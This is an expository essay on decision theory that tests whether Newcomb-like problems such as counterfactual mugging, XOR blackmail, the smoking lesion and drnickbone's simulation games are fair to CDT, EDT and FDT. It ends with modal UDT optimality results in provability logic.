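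In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Over both results,

- *V*(pay if asked) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- *V*(refuse if asked) = $0

The payoff in counterfactual mugging depends on the coin and on how the agent would answer Omega's request for $100, so the problem is fair if payoffs may depend on an agent's whole policy. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, because by the time Omega asks they know that the coin landed tails and that paying the $100 will gain them nothing. Their average payoff is $0. The calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares use for transparent boxes favours paying, since it still counts the heads case after the agent has seen tails.

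Paying seems harder to defend here than in the desert. A hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, whereas someone who pays Omega has only lost $100. This is partly because the agent pays after one result of the coin toss and is rewarded only after the other. Suppose instead that Omega asked for $100 whichever way the coin fell, and then gave the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. An agent who always paid would gain $9,900 every time, and one who always refused would gain nothing.

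XOR blackmail has a different loser. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always right and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and foresees whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. If the probability of termites is *t*, her average payoffs are

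- *V*(pay on receiving the letter) = −$1,000,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*)
- *V*(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × *t*

Only the policy and the termites affect the result, and termites are equally likely whatever the policy, so the problem passes. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *t*). If one house in a hundred has termites, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges payers the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which makes the gap a full $1,000 but doesn't change the ranking.)

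Followers of CDT and FDT refuse. A follower of EDT pays, because once she has the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she does. Knowing in advance that she is going to pay doesn't help her.

Looking only at people who received letters would reverse the ranking. Every payer who gets a letter has a sound house and loses $1,000, while every refuser who gets one has termites and loses $1,000,000. But the refusers' policy affected only which of them got letters, not which of them had termites. So even when a problem passes the swap test, comparing winners and losers can mislead if we count only the people who made a particular observation.

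### Does a branch that never happens count?

All four of these problems can reward or punish an agent for what she would have done in circumstances that never arise. A hitchhiker left in the desert never reaches the city, where she would have refused to pay the driver. When Omega's coin lands heads, Omega doesn't ask for $100. Yudkowsky's 2010 definition seems to exclude such cases, while the phrase "in the dilemma at hand" could be read as including or excluding them.

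There is a good reason to count such behaviour. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail story, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would do $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose she mistakes 9 in 10,000 refusers for payers. Those 9 receive the demand and refuse it, so refusers lose $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. As her error rate falls to zero, the refusers' average loss falls smoothly to zero too, and at zero they no longer receive any demands. It would be strange if refusing counted as behaviour in the dilemma when it happened 9 times in 10,000, but stopped counting when the blackmailer's predictions became slightly more accurate.

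But we can't count everything an agent would do anywhere, or it would be fair to punish people for choices in unrelated games. A natural rule is that a branch belongs to the problem if at least one available policy could lead the agent there. Someone who would pay the driver can reach the city, and someone who would leave the $1,000 can find a full box. But no policy in the mind reader's game leads to Newcomb's problem, so a reward for would-be two-boxers still depends on a choice outside the game.

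Suppose a second visitor gives $10,000 to any agent who would refuse Omega's request, and offers the agent no choices. On its own, this game is like the mind reader's, and losing it is no evidence of how well the agent chooses. Now suppose the agent opens a door, knowing that the second visitor is behind it with probability *r* and that Omega is there otherwise. Omega's request is now a possible branch of the same problem. Agents who would pay Omega get (1 − *r*) × $4,950 on average, and agents who would refuse get *r* × $10,000. Refusing is the better policy if *r* is more than about 33%, so a sensible agent should now take the second visitor's payment into account, although it was irrelevant when the game was separate.

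This rule's weakness is that it depends on when the problem starts. If the transparent problem starts when the agent sees a full box B, there are only two payoffs, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. The problem still passes the swap test, but a follower of FDT now ends up $1,000 poorer than a follower of CDT. Similarly, if Omega's problem starts after the coin has landed tails, the agent is only deciding whether to give away $100, and only followers of FDT lose money.

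Yudkowsky and Soares write that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. In these two cases, that is true only if the problem starts before the prediction or the coin toss. They could reply that a comparison that starts in front of a full box leaves out the 99 in 100 two-boxers who find the box empty. That is a strong reply if we are asking which policy to have. But someone who asks what to do now that the box is full can accept that figure and still say that those two-boxers aren't in her position.

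### Lesions and character traits

The smoking lesion is the usual example of a problem where EDT does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give it nearly the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. A lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Her average payoffs are:

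| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the lesion | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Doesn't have it | $991,000 | $990,000 |

In the smoking lesion problem, two smokers with the same policy can end up $980,000 apart, so the problem fails the swap test. It is still theory-extensional, like the prize for blue eyes. Greene imagines testing the theories in a population where a fixed share of people get the lesion through a process that no one's choice or theory affects. In such a test, abstaining prevents no cancer and costs $1,000. A raw comparison would still put abstainers ahead of smokers by hundreds of thousands of dollars, nearly all of it due to the lesion.

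Even the $1,000 probably doesn't count against EDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem gives EDT's followers false beliefs. If a follower of EDT lives among others like her and they all abstain, smoking isn't correlated with the lesion among them, and her reason for abstaining disappears. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who, unknown to her, decide differently. She would also have to be unsure of her own desires. If she noticed that she longed to smoke, the longing would already be evidence of the lesion, and smoking would give her no further evidence. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence". Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the problem. XOR blackmail makes a better case against EDT, because EDT's followers pay even when they know their own desires and all their beliefs are true.

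FDT's defenders also blame a lesion for poor results in Joyce's Murder Lesion case. An agent is aiming at a despot. If she shoots, life in her country will improve by 10 units if she hits and get worse by 30 if she misses. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of those shooters miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and all of those shooters hit. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters average −16.7, compared with 0 for those who don't shoot. But if everyone shot, the average would be 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2.

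The case as described doesn't say how the lesion interferes with the agent's reasoning. Under one assumption about this, *Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that FDT recommends shooting, because the lesion is no more common among people whose reasoning controls their trigger finger than in the general population. The paper accepts that shooters may do worse on average, but attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. The swap test supports that excuse, since a shooter with the lesion and a shooter without it get different results. The same excuse applies to theories that recommend smoking, since smokers get cancer more often because of their lesions, not their smoking.

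The philosopher Andy Egan's psychopath button is harder to classify. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live among them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan's story has no amounts, so suppose that getting rid of psychopaths is worth $1,000 to her and her life is worth $1,000,000. Then

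- *V*(press) = $1,000 if she isn't a psychopath, or −$1,000,000 if she is
- *V*(don't press) = $0

Egan offered the case as a counterexample to CDT. A follower of CDT treats her character as fixed, so she wants to press if she puts the chance that she is a psychopath below about 0.1%. As she becomes inclined to press, that chance rises. If she deliberates as Joyce recommends, she ends up nearly certain that she won't press, though there is still a small chance that she will. A follower of EDT doesn't press, because pressing would be terrible news.

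If psychopathy is a condition that exists apart from the agent's choices, like a lesion, the problem fails the swap test, because two people who both press can have different characters and only the psychopath dies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* favors another reading, on which a psychopath is just someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. The agent's decision procedure then determines both whether she presses and whether she is a psychopath, so a follower of FDT refrains because pressing would make her one.

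That reading makes the payoff depend on dispositions, but perhaps the wrong ones. If being a psychopath just meant being willing to press this button, the problem would pass the fairness test, with payoffs of −$1,000,000 for pressing and $0 for refraining. But the dispositions the paper describes cover many circumstances, real and hypothetical. Two agents could both be willing to press this button but differ in how they would treat a stranger or a rival. If only one of them counts as a psychopath, they get different payoffs for the same behaviour in the same dilemma. The problem then passes only if an agent's policy also includes how they would act in other situations.

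### Versions that punish randomizing

Nozick's rule about coin-flippers also gives a payoff function. Suppose the predictor is perfect, reads only the probability *p* that the agent takes one box, and leaves box B empty for anyone who randomizes. The payoffs are then

- *V*(*p*) = $1,000,000 if *p* = 1
- *V*(*p*) = $1,000 × (1 − *p*) if *p* is less than 1

An agent who tosses a fair coin now averages $500, instead of the $500,500 she would get from a predictor that filled the box half the time. An agent who takes one box with probability 99.9% averages $1, which is less than an agent who is certain to take both boxes gets. Despite these harsh payoffs, the problem passes the swap test if policies may include probabilities, and fails only if they must list definite acts. The rule doesn't change the ranking of the three theories, because none of them tells its followers to randomize here. Followers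 of CDT get $1,000, and followers of the other two get $1,000,000.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether each problem is fair under the four definitions, assuming it starts before any prediction or coin toss. In the problems that are fair when payoffs may depend on an agent's whole policy, FDT's followers never end up poorer than followers of rival theories. But these problems aren't a random sample of fair problems, since FDT's proponents devised some of them, including XOR blackmail, to show the rival theories' faults.

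| Problem | Decision-determined | Depends only on choices and policies | Depends only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand | Theory-extensional | Whose followers are poorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes | yes | yes | CDT |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | yes | yes | yes | yes | CDT |
| Death in Damascus | yes | yes | yes | yes | CDT, if they sometimes flee |
| Transparent Newcomb | apparently not | yes | if unreached branches count | yes | CDT and EDT |
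| Parfit's hitchhiker, if the driver predicts payment | apparently not | yes | if unreached branches count | yes | CDT and EDT |
| Counterfactual mugging | apparently not | yes | if unreached branches count | yes | CDT and EDT |
| XOR blackmail | apparently not | yes | if unreached branches count | yes | EDT |
| Newcomb's problem with an empty box for randomizers | not according to Yudkowsky | if policies include probabilities | if behaviour includes probabilities | yes | CDT |
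| Smoking lesion | no | no | no, and EDT's followers have false beliefs | yes | EDT, if they abstain |
| Psychopath button, character as a separate trait | no | no | no | yes | depends on who has the trait |
| Psychopath button, character as a set of dispositions | only if the dispositions concern this button | depends on the scope of "policies" | only if the dispositions concern this button | yes | CDT, if they sometimes press |

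## Problems that pass the test and still single out one theory

In the standard problems that pass the swap test, followers of FDT do at least as well as their rivals, provided the problem starts early enough. Defenders of FDT rely on this record. A critic in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) imagined a government that tortured everyone who believed in FDT. A reader replied that anyone can invent such a world for any theory, and that FDT wins on the fair problems. This answers the torture law well, because that law fails the swap test: if two people behave identically, only the believer suffers. But some games pass the test and still have a predetermined loser. The simplest way to build one is to put a fixed copy of one agent into the environment.

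### Acting differently from Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a game in a footnote. They call their follower of FDT Fiona, and her rivals Carl (CDT) and Eve (EDT). An experimenter keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Suppose that the player and the copy each press a left or a right button, and that the player pays $100 if they match. If the copy presses left, the payoffs are

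*V*(left) = −$100 and *V*(right) = $0.

The rule depends only on which button the player presses. Fiona's copy presses left whoever is playing, so anyone who presses left pays the fine, and the game passes the swap test. Carl can avoid the fine by pressing right, but Fiona can't, because her copy reasons as she does and presses the same button. If she had chosen right, her copy would have too, and the fine would have been for pressing right.

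The swap test misses this because it compares different agents in one fixed environment and doesn't check whether the environment would have been different if Fiona had chosen differently. For Carl, the game is the same as one where a sign on the wall warns that the left button costs $100. Fiona would do well in the game with the sign.

She could also escape most of the harm if she and her copy tossed separate coins. If each presses left with probability *f*, they match with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)², which is lowest when *f* is one half. Fiona then pays $50 on average, but so does everyone else, since nobody can beat chance against a fair coin. So she is certain to lose only if the copy's choice is certain to match hers.

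Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They propose comparing her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl":

| Player | Game with a copy of Fiona | Game with a copy of Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | −$100 | $0, if she can work out what Carl does |
| Carl | $0, if he can work out what Fiona does | −$100 |

Under this proposal, Fiona's −$100 is compared with Carl's −$100, so neither theory does better. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma need no adjustment, because the forecast or the twin always matches whoever is playing.

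Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how, in general, to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an analogous problem for another, or whether an analogue always exists. In the button game, we just replace Fiona's copy with Carl's. In a more complicated environment, we would first have to find the parts that compute what Fiona would do, and these parts might not carry her name or contain her program.

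### Boxes filled for somebody else

In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), the LessWrong user drnickbone built two games with this structure. TDT (timeless decision theory) is Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, and the differences between the two theories don't matter for these games.

In the first game, Omega offers the usual two boxes and explains how it filled them. Box A holds $1,000. Before the player entered, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both.

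A follower of TDT can't separate her own decision from the simulated one. If she takes both boxes, so did the simulated agent, and she gets $1,000. She therefore takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so he knows box B is full. He takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A follower of EDT does the same, because her choice gives her no new evidence about an agent who runs a different theory.

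Let *s* be the probability that the simulated agent takes only box B, and *p* the probability that the player does. The average payoff is

*V* = $1,000,000 × *s* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*).

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, *s* equals *p*. In drnickbone's game, *s* is 1 whoever plays, so the payoff varies only with *p* and the game passes the swap test. Followers of TDT get only $1,000 less than followers of CDT, but drnickbone points out that box A could hold anything up to $1,000,000. If it held $900,000, a follower of TDT would leave it and get $1,000,000, while a follower of CDT would get $1,900,000.

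For contrast, drnickbone describes an openly unfair problem called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the player runs TDT and fills it for everyone else. In the game with the simulation, Omega never examines the player.

The second game is much worse for TDT. One of ten numbered boxes holds $1,000,000, and the player may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the lowest-numbered one.

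The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 10%. A follower of TDT gets the full 10% only by choosing among the boxes with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1. Followers of other theories can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000, while she averages $100,000. With a thousand boxes she would average $1,000. Since the money is in box 1 whoever plays, the payoff depends only on how likely the player is to take that box, and the game passes the test.

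Tossing a coin helped Fiona because it left her rivals with nothing to exploit, but here they can exploit the tie-breaking rule. One commenter suggested that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities by counting choices over many simulations. Which box had the lowest count would then be random, so a rival who always took box 1 would win only a tenth of the time. But Omega might be able to prove from the program that the probabilities are equal, or it could treat them as equal unless, say, a billion simulations showed a significant difference.

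### Whether the players face the same problem

Several commenters on drnickbone's post objected that the players don't face the same problem. A follower of CDT knows he isn't the simulated agent, because that agent ran TDT. A follower of TDT can't rule out that she is the simulated agent, who hears the same announcement. She lacks this information because she follows TDT, not because of anything she decides. One commenter agreed that this was unfair but thought Yudkowsky's definition of fairness failed to capture it.

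This complaint reverses the one that Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, made about Newcomb's problem. Chloe and Erica had the same evidence but different amounts of money in front of them. In drnickbone's first game, both players have $1,001,000 in front of them, but their evidence differs. Erica's standard requires the players to have the same evidence, so a one-boxer can reject Chloe's excuse and still excuse the follower of TDT. A two-boxer can't use Chloe's excuse here, because TDT's followers had as much money available as anyone else.

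How much the evidence differs depends on what Omega reveals. Suppose that Alice and Bob run TDT programs that are identical except for a code comment containing their own name, which has no effect when the program runs. Omega shows them that it simulated Alice's program. Alice has to take one box, and gets $1,000,000. Bob can see that the program isn't quite his, so he predicts that the simulated Alice took one box, takes both himself, and gets $1,001,000. They follow the same theory, so this version singles out a program rather than a theory.

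But as drnickbone noted, each version of TDT would still lose in the game that simulates that version. And if Omega said only that it had simulated some agent running TDT, Bob couldn't rule out being that agent and would have to take one box too.

Some commenters also worried that an agent who treats a code comment as a reason to act differently would refuse to cooperate with near-copies of himself in a prisoner's dilemma. Bob's defenders replied that he and Alice are in symmetrical positions there, since each faces a program that differs from their own by one comment, and that they can notice this and both cooperate. The box game lacks this symmetry because the simulated Alice is dealing with a simulation of herself and Bob is not.

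Another variation gives both theories' followers the same chance of being simulated. Omega tosses a fair coin, then simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, it fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. Followers of TDT take one box and followers of CDT take both, so box B is full only on tails:

- *TDT:* 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- *CDT:* 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

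(The comment that introduced this version gives $500,500 for CDT, which is an arithmetic error.) Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy makes no difference here. If we swap the names of the two theories, we get the same problem, and CDT's followers are still $1,000 ahead.

Another commenter replied that CDT is still making a mistake, and only "happens to pay it less dearly". We can check this by varying what each theory recommends:

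| | Rival theory recommends one box | Rival theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

An agent gets $499,000 more if her own theory recommends taking one box, whatever the rival theory recommends. TDT's followers therefore do as well as they can, but CDT's followers do better because they benefit from TDT's advice without following it. A third commenter proposed defining unfair problems as those in which "winning as much as possible" differs from winning more than every other possible agent. To apply that definition, we have to say what would have happened if TDT had recommended taking both boxes. A follower of CDT would answer that the simulation would have come out the same, because it was already over.

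### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also lose because she is too good at calculating. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run her whole program, so it has to reason about the program in general terms. She can run the predictor's program to learn its forecast before she chooses.

Once she knows the forecast, she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, so it leaves box B empty and she gets only $1,000. An agent who couldn't work out the forecast might treat the forecast as linked to her own choice, take one box and get $1,000,000.

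Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates policies by the beliefs an agent had before making any observations, doesn't always avoid this result. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The stronger axioms are enough to prove that the other side's axioms never lead to false conclusions, so in a sense each side knows what the other will do. A version of UDT that searches for proofs about its own choices takes one box for the right reasons in one of the two cases the post works through and both boxes in the other, so extra computing power doesn't always hurt.

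LessWrong's index of posts on *Agent Simulates Predictor* includes one that asks whether the problem is fair. The argument that it is unfair is that the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm, because the predictor can only forecast agents below a certain complexity. Suppose the predictor leaves box B empty whenever it can't tell what an agent will do. One agent has a three-line program that takes one box. Another takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. They have the same policy, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, so this version fails the swap test.

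Yudkowsky and Soares called Newcomb's problem fair to anyone who takes one box predictably. The word "predictably" adds almost nothing when the predictor is strong, but when it is weak, whether an agent is predictable depends on her program as well as her policy.

The case for calling the problem fair depends on repeating it over many rounds, with the agent and the predictor both knowing the results of all earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them and improves with experience. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however complicated her program is. In the long run, an agent who always takes one box averages close to $1,000,000 per round and one who always takes both averages close to $1,000, so the average payoff depends only on the policy.

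This is a good argument about the long-run average, but it doesn't show that a single round is fair. Without a record to learn from, the predictor still has to rely on what it can infer from the program. Repetition also gives a follower of CDT who cares about later rounds an ordinary causal reason to take one box now, because her choice will affect later forecasts.

People also disagree about whether losing here should count against a theory. Being better at prediction can make an agent poorer in ordinary bargaining, which seems wrong. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would earn it nothing. It gets $1 and the human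 gets $9.

Some people accept this as a normal hazard of dealing with others. Others think the loss counts against a theory if an improved theory could win here without losing elsewhere. They suggest that an agent could first identify the kind of problem she faces, then use whichever theory does best on it. Their opponents suspect that any theory that did well on problems like this would do worse on others.

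### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that a TDT agent would have no reason to change her own decision theory if payoffs depended only on the type of decision she made. Wei Dai replied in August 2009 with a counterexample. Omega has built two TDT agents that can't modify themselves and asks you to submit a third agent. Omega's agents can read the new agent's source code. Two of the three agents, chosen at random, then play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they have. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

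Suppose you submit a CDT agent, which will defect. Each TDT agent has a one-half chance of facing the other TDT agent, who will do whatever it does:

- *Cooperate:* 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5
- *Defect:* 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and your CDT agent gets 6 if it plays. If you submit a TDT agent instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. Dai concluded that you should submit a CDT agent even if you follow TDT yourself. If you had to play in person and the stakes were high enough, you would want to turn yourself into an agent that defects.

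The game seems to pass the swap test. Omega's agents would also cooperate if you submitted a simple program that always cooperated or always defected, so any cooperator gets 5 and any defector gets 6. But Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class he had in mind, because the two theories face different payoffs:

| Agent submitted | Payoff if it cooperates | Payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
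| TDT | 5 | 1 |
| CDT | 5 | 6 |

The 1 in the top row is what a TDT agent would get if TDT recommended defecting, since the other TDT agents would then defect too. The swap test never uses this number because no TDT agent defects in this game. Yudkowsky's complaint, like the one about the boxes, therefore concerns what would have happened if the theory had recommended something else.

Yudkowsky also asked whether the TDT agents might defect whenever someone submits a CDT agent, to discourage people from submitting one. The CDT agent would then get only 1. He considered who gets to commit first an open problem. Such a threat also needs someone who will respond to it, and it can't prevent a random mutation. If a CDT agent is born by mutation into a population of TDT agents who can't tell that it is different, it will earn 6 per game while its neighbours earn 5 from one another.

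Larger populations make the advantage easier to see. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) discusses a version with one CDT agent and 99 followers of logical decision theories, the family that includes TDT and FDT. Nobody knows anyone else's code, so the 99 have to cooperate with everyone to avoid defecting against each other. With Dai's payoffs and one game between each pair, the CDT agent earns 99 × 6 = 594, and each of the others earns 98 × 5 = 490. If the others defected too, every agent would earn only 99.

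Yudkowsky answers with a story in which a logical decision theorist sees a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if her algorithm leads to picking up the bill. She leaves it there, so the orphanage is safe. A follower of CDT then takes the bill and ends up $20 richer, and the orphanage is still safe. It would be odd to call her choice a mistake just because he has the extra $20. But a follower of CDT would reply that the orphanage was already either standing or destroyed when she saw the bill.

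Some population games that look fair fail the swap test. *Decision Theory Paradox* describes a three-player prisoner's dilemma involving TDT agents, agents who always defect, and "CliqueBots", who cooperate only when both other players are CliqueBots. Over time the CliqueBots take over, whatever the starting proportions. According to the post, the set-up looks "perfectly fair" to TDT agents, yet they lose. This is partly because CliqueBots respond to what another player is. If we replaced a CliqueBot with an agent that behaved identically but wasn't one, the other CliqueBots would stop cooperating with it.

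### A predictor that goes by nationality

William MacAskill raises a different difficulty for FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that Scots tend to take one box and English people both, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent or represent her reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, as it did when the predictor looked only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT.

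Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, that 90% of Scots take one box, and that 90% of English people take both. The predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. The average payoffs are

- *One-boxers:* 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- *Two-boxers:* 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Everyone would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so the fact that one-boxers are $799,000 richer on average isn't a reason to take one. A Scot who takes both gets $1,001,000, and an English person who takes one gets nothing. The problem fails the swap test. An agent who knows her own nationality gets no further evidence about box B from her choice, so even EDT would tell her to take both.

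MacAskill's broader objection is that FDT needs a sharp distinction between predictions and correlations, and that none exists. Suppose a physical process makes people take one box and also puts money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at the process, infers who will take one box, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects FDT's adherents to recommend one box in this case, and he can't see why it should matter that a person was involved.

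But they could recommend two boxes in both cases. If the person looks only at the physical process, someone who had that process but took both boxes would still find the money, so the problem fails the swap test either way.

He also imagines making the process gradually more like a predictor, until some tiny change makes FDT switch from two boxes to one. A sudden switch isn't necessarily a fault, because the two options can be worth almost the same where it happens. Suppose a fraction *w* of the forecast depends on the agent's policy and the rest on nationality. Taking one box then gains her *w* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so the options are worth the same when *w* is 0.1%, and taking one box is better above that.

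This reply assumes that *w* has a definite value, but MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if its users read the sign as we do, but does the same sums as ours if they read it the opposite way. MacAskill thinks that only the users' reading determines which algorithm it runs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) sketches a version of FDT intended to avoid his objections and Schwarz's.

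If MacAskill is right, it may also be a matter of interpretation whether a machine contains a copy of Fiona. That would make Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy even harder to state, since it requires us to find her copy and replace it with Carl's. The swap test avoids this difficulty because it compares only policies and payoffs, but for the same reason it can't show that a game was built around her.

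## Proofs that one procedure does best on every fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture that, if "fair" can be made precise, one decision theory will do at least as well as every rival on every fair problem. A problem for this conjecture is that followers of TDT earn less than their rivals in drnickbone's box games, which pass the swap test. The nearest thing to a proof concerns idealized agents that choose by searching for mathematical proofs, and it works only because the agent may use different axioms for different problems.

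### Agents and problems written as formulas

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the logic of provability to build programs that cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. These programs, called modal agents, base every choice on whether a proof system can prove certain statements. The usual system is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs and about its own proofs.

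A modal decision problem has one formula for each outcome, and exactly one of them is true once we fill in what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, "box B is full" can be the same formula as "the agent takes only box B", which amounts to having a predictor that runs the agent's program. The agent can't also run the problem, because the two programs would call each other forever. It can only check what is provable about the problem in Peano arithmetic (PA).

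Vladimir Slepnev's modal UDT ranks the outcomes from best to worst and lists the acts in a fixed order. Starting with the best outcome and working down, it checks for each act in turn whether PA can prove "if I take this act, I get this outcome". It takes the first act for which there is a proof. If PA can prove no such statement, it takes the first act on its list. No real program could do this, since a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. The model therefore gives the agent an oracle that determines whether a proof exists.

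The order of the search matters because "if I press left, I get $10" is automatically true of an agent that doesn't press left. Suppose left pays $5 and right pays $10. A careless agent might press left after proving "if I press right, I get nothing", which would be true only because the agent doesn't press right. Modal UDT's search order prevents this. If PA proved "if I press left, I get $10", the agent would press left and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent then tries "if I press right, I get $10", which PA easily proves, and presses right.

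### Fallenstein's theorem

Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined a stricter version of the swap test for these problems. A problem is *provably extensional* if the proof system can prove that agents who take the same act get the same outcome. This always holds if the payoff rule only runs the agent and never refers to what PA can prove about it.

Fallenstein's theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom we can add to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get. It assumes that there are finitely many acts and outcomes, that chance plays no part, and that the agent can search through proofs without limit. The proof has four steps:

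1. The outcome depends only on the act, so there is a true table with one outcome for each act.
2. We add this table to PA as an axiom.
3. The enlarged system can now prove that the best act leads to the best outcome, so the agent's search will stop there if it hasn't stopped already.
4. If the search stops earlier, the agent takes some other act that provably leads to an outcome at least as good. The system proves only truths, so the agent really gets that outcome.

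Here is an example with two buttons. Left pays $10 if PA is consistent (free of contradictions), and right pays $10 if it isn't. Otherwise a button pays nothing. PA is consistent, so left pays $10 and right pays $0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. Modal UDT checks four statements in this order:

1. *Left leads to $10.* An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including this statement, so the agent would press left and get nothing. PA can follow that reasoning. If it could also prove that left leads to $10, it could prove its own consistency, so there is no proof.
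2. *Right leads to $10.* If there were a proof, the agent would press right and get nothing, and PA would have proved a falsehood.
3. *Left leads to $0.* If there were a proof, the agent would press left and get $10, so again PA would have proved a falsehood.
4. *Right leads to $0.* PA can prove this. An inconsistent PA would have made the agent press left, so if the agent presses right, PA is consistent and right pays nothing.

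The agent presses right and gets nothing, because this is the only result it can prove. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the first statement has a short proof, so the agent presses left and gets $10.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* mostly removes the worry that adding the payoff table as an axiom is a little like giving the agent the answers. It proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any modal rival on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. This is because the search eventually reaches the rival's act and outcome, unless it first stops at something at least as good. According to a comment on the post, the axioms needn't mention the problem. It is enough to add that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on for enough layers.

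The number of layers needed depends on the problem, and no fixed number is enough for all of them. Fallenstein also proved that every modal agent does badly on some provably extensional problem built around a copy of it, much like "act differently from Fiona". An agent with an extra layer of axioms can do well on that problem, because the copy still uses the weaker axioms and the stronger agent can prove which button the copy presses, then press the other one. But this doesn't help Fiona, since an agent with more axioms isn't the agent in the environment. Her theory still fails to match its rivals on every fair problem, though her loss may be excusable if she loses only because her rivals know something she can't work out, as an agent with ten years to think might lose to one with eleven.

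The theorem covers Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma if the predictor or twin runs the agent's program. It doesn't directly cover transparent boxes or counterfactual mugging, because a modal agent makes one choice without observing anything first. To include transparent boxes, we would have to treat each of the four policies as a single act.

### Predictors that search for proofs

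Patrick LaVictoire showed that no modal agent can win both of the following problems, in which the environment reasons about the agent by proof. In the first, a predictor pays $10 if PA proves that the agent will press left. In the second, the predictor pays $10 if PA proves that the agent will press right. An agent that always presses left wins the first prize, and one that always presses right wins the second.

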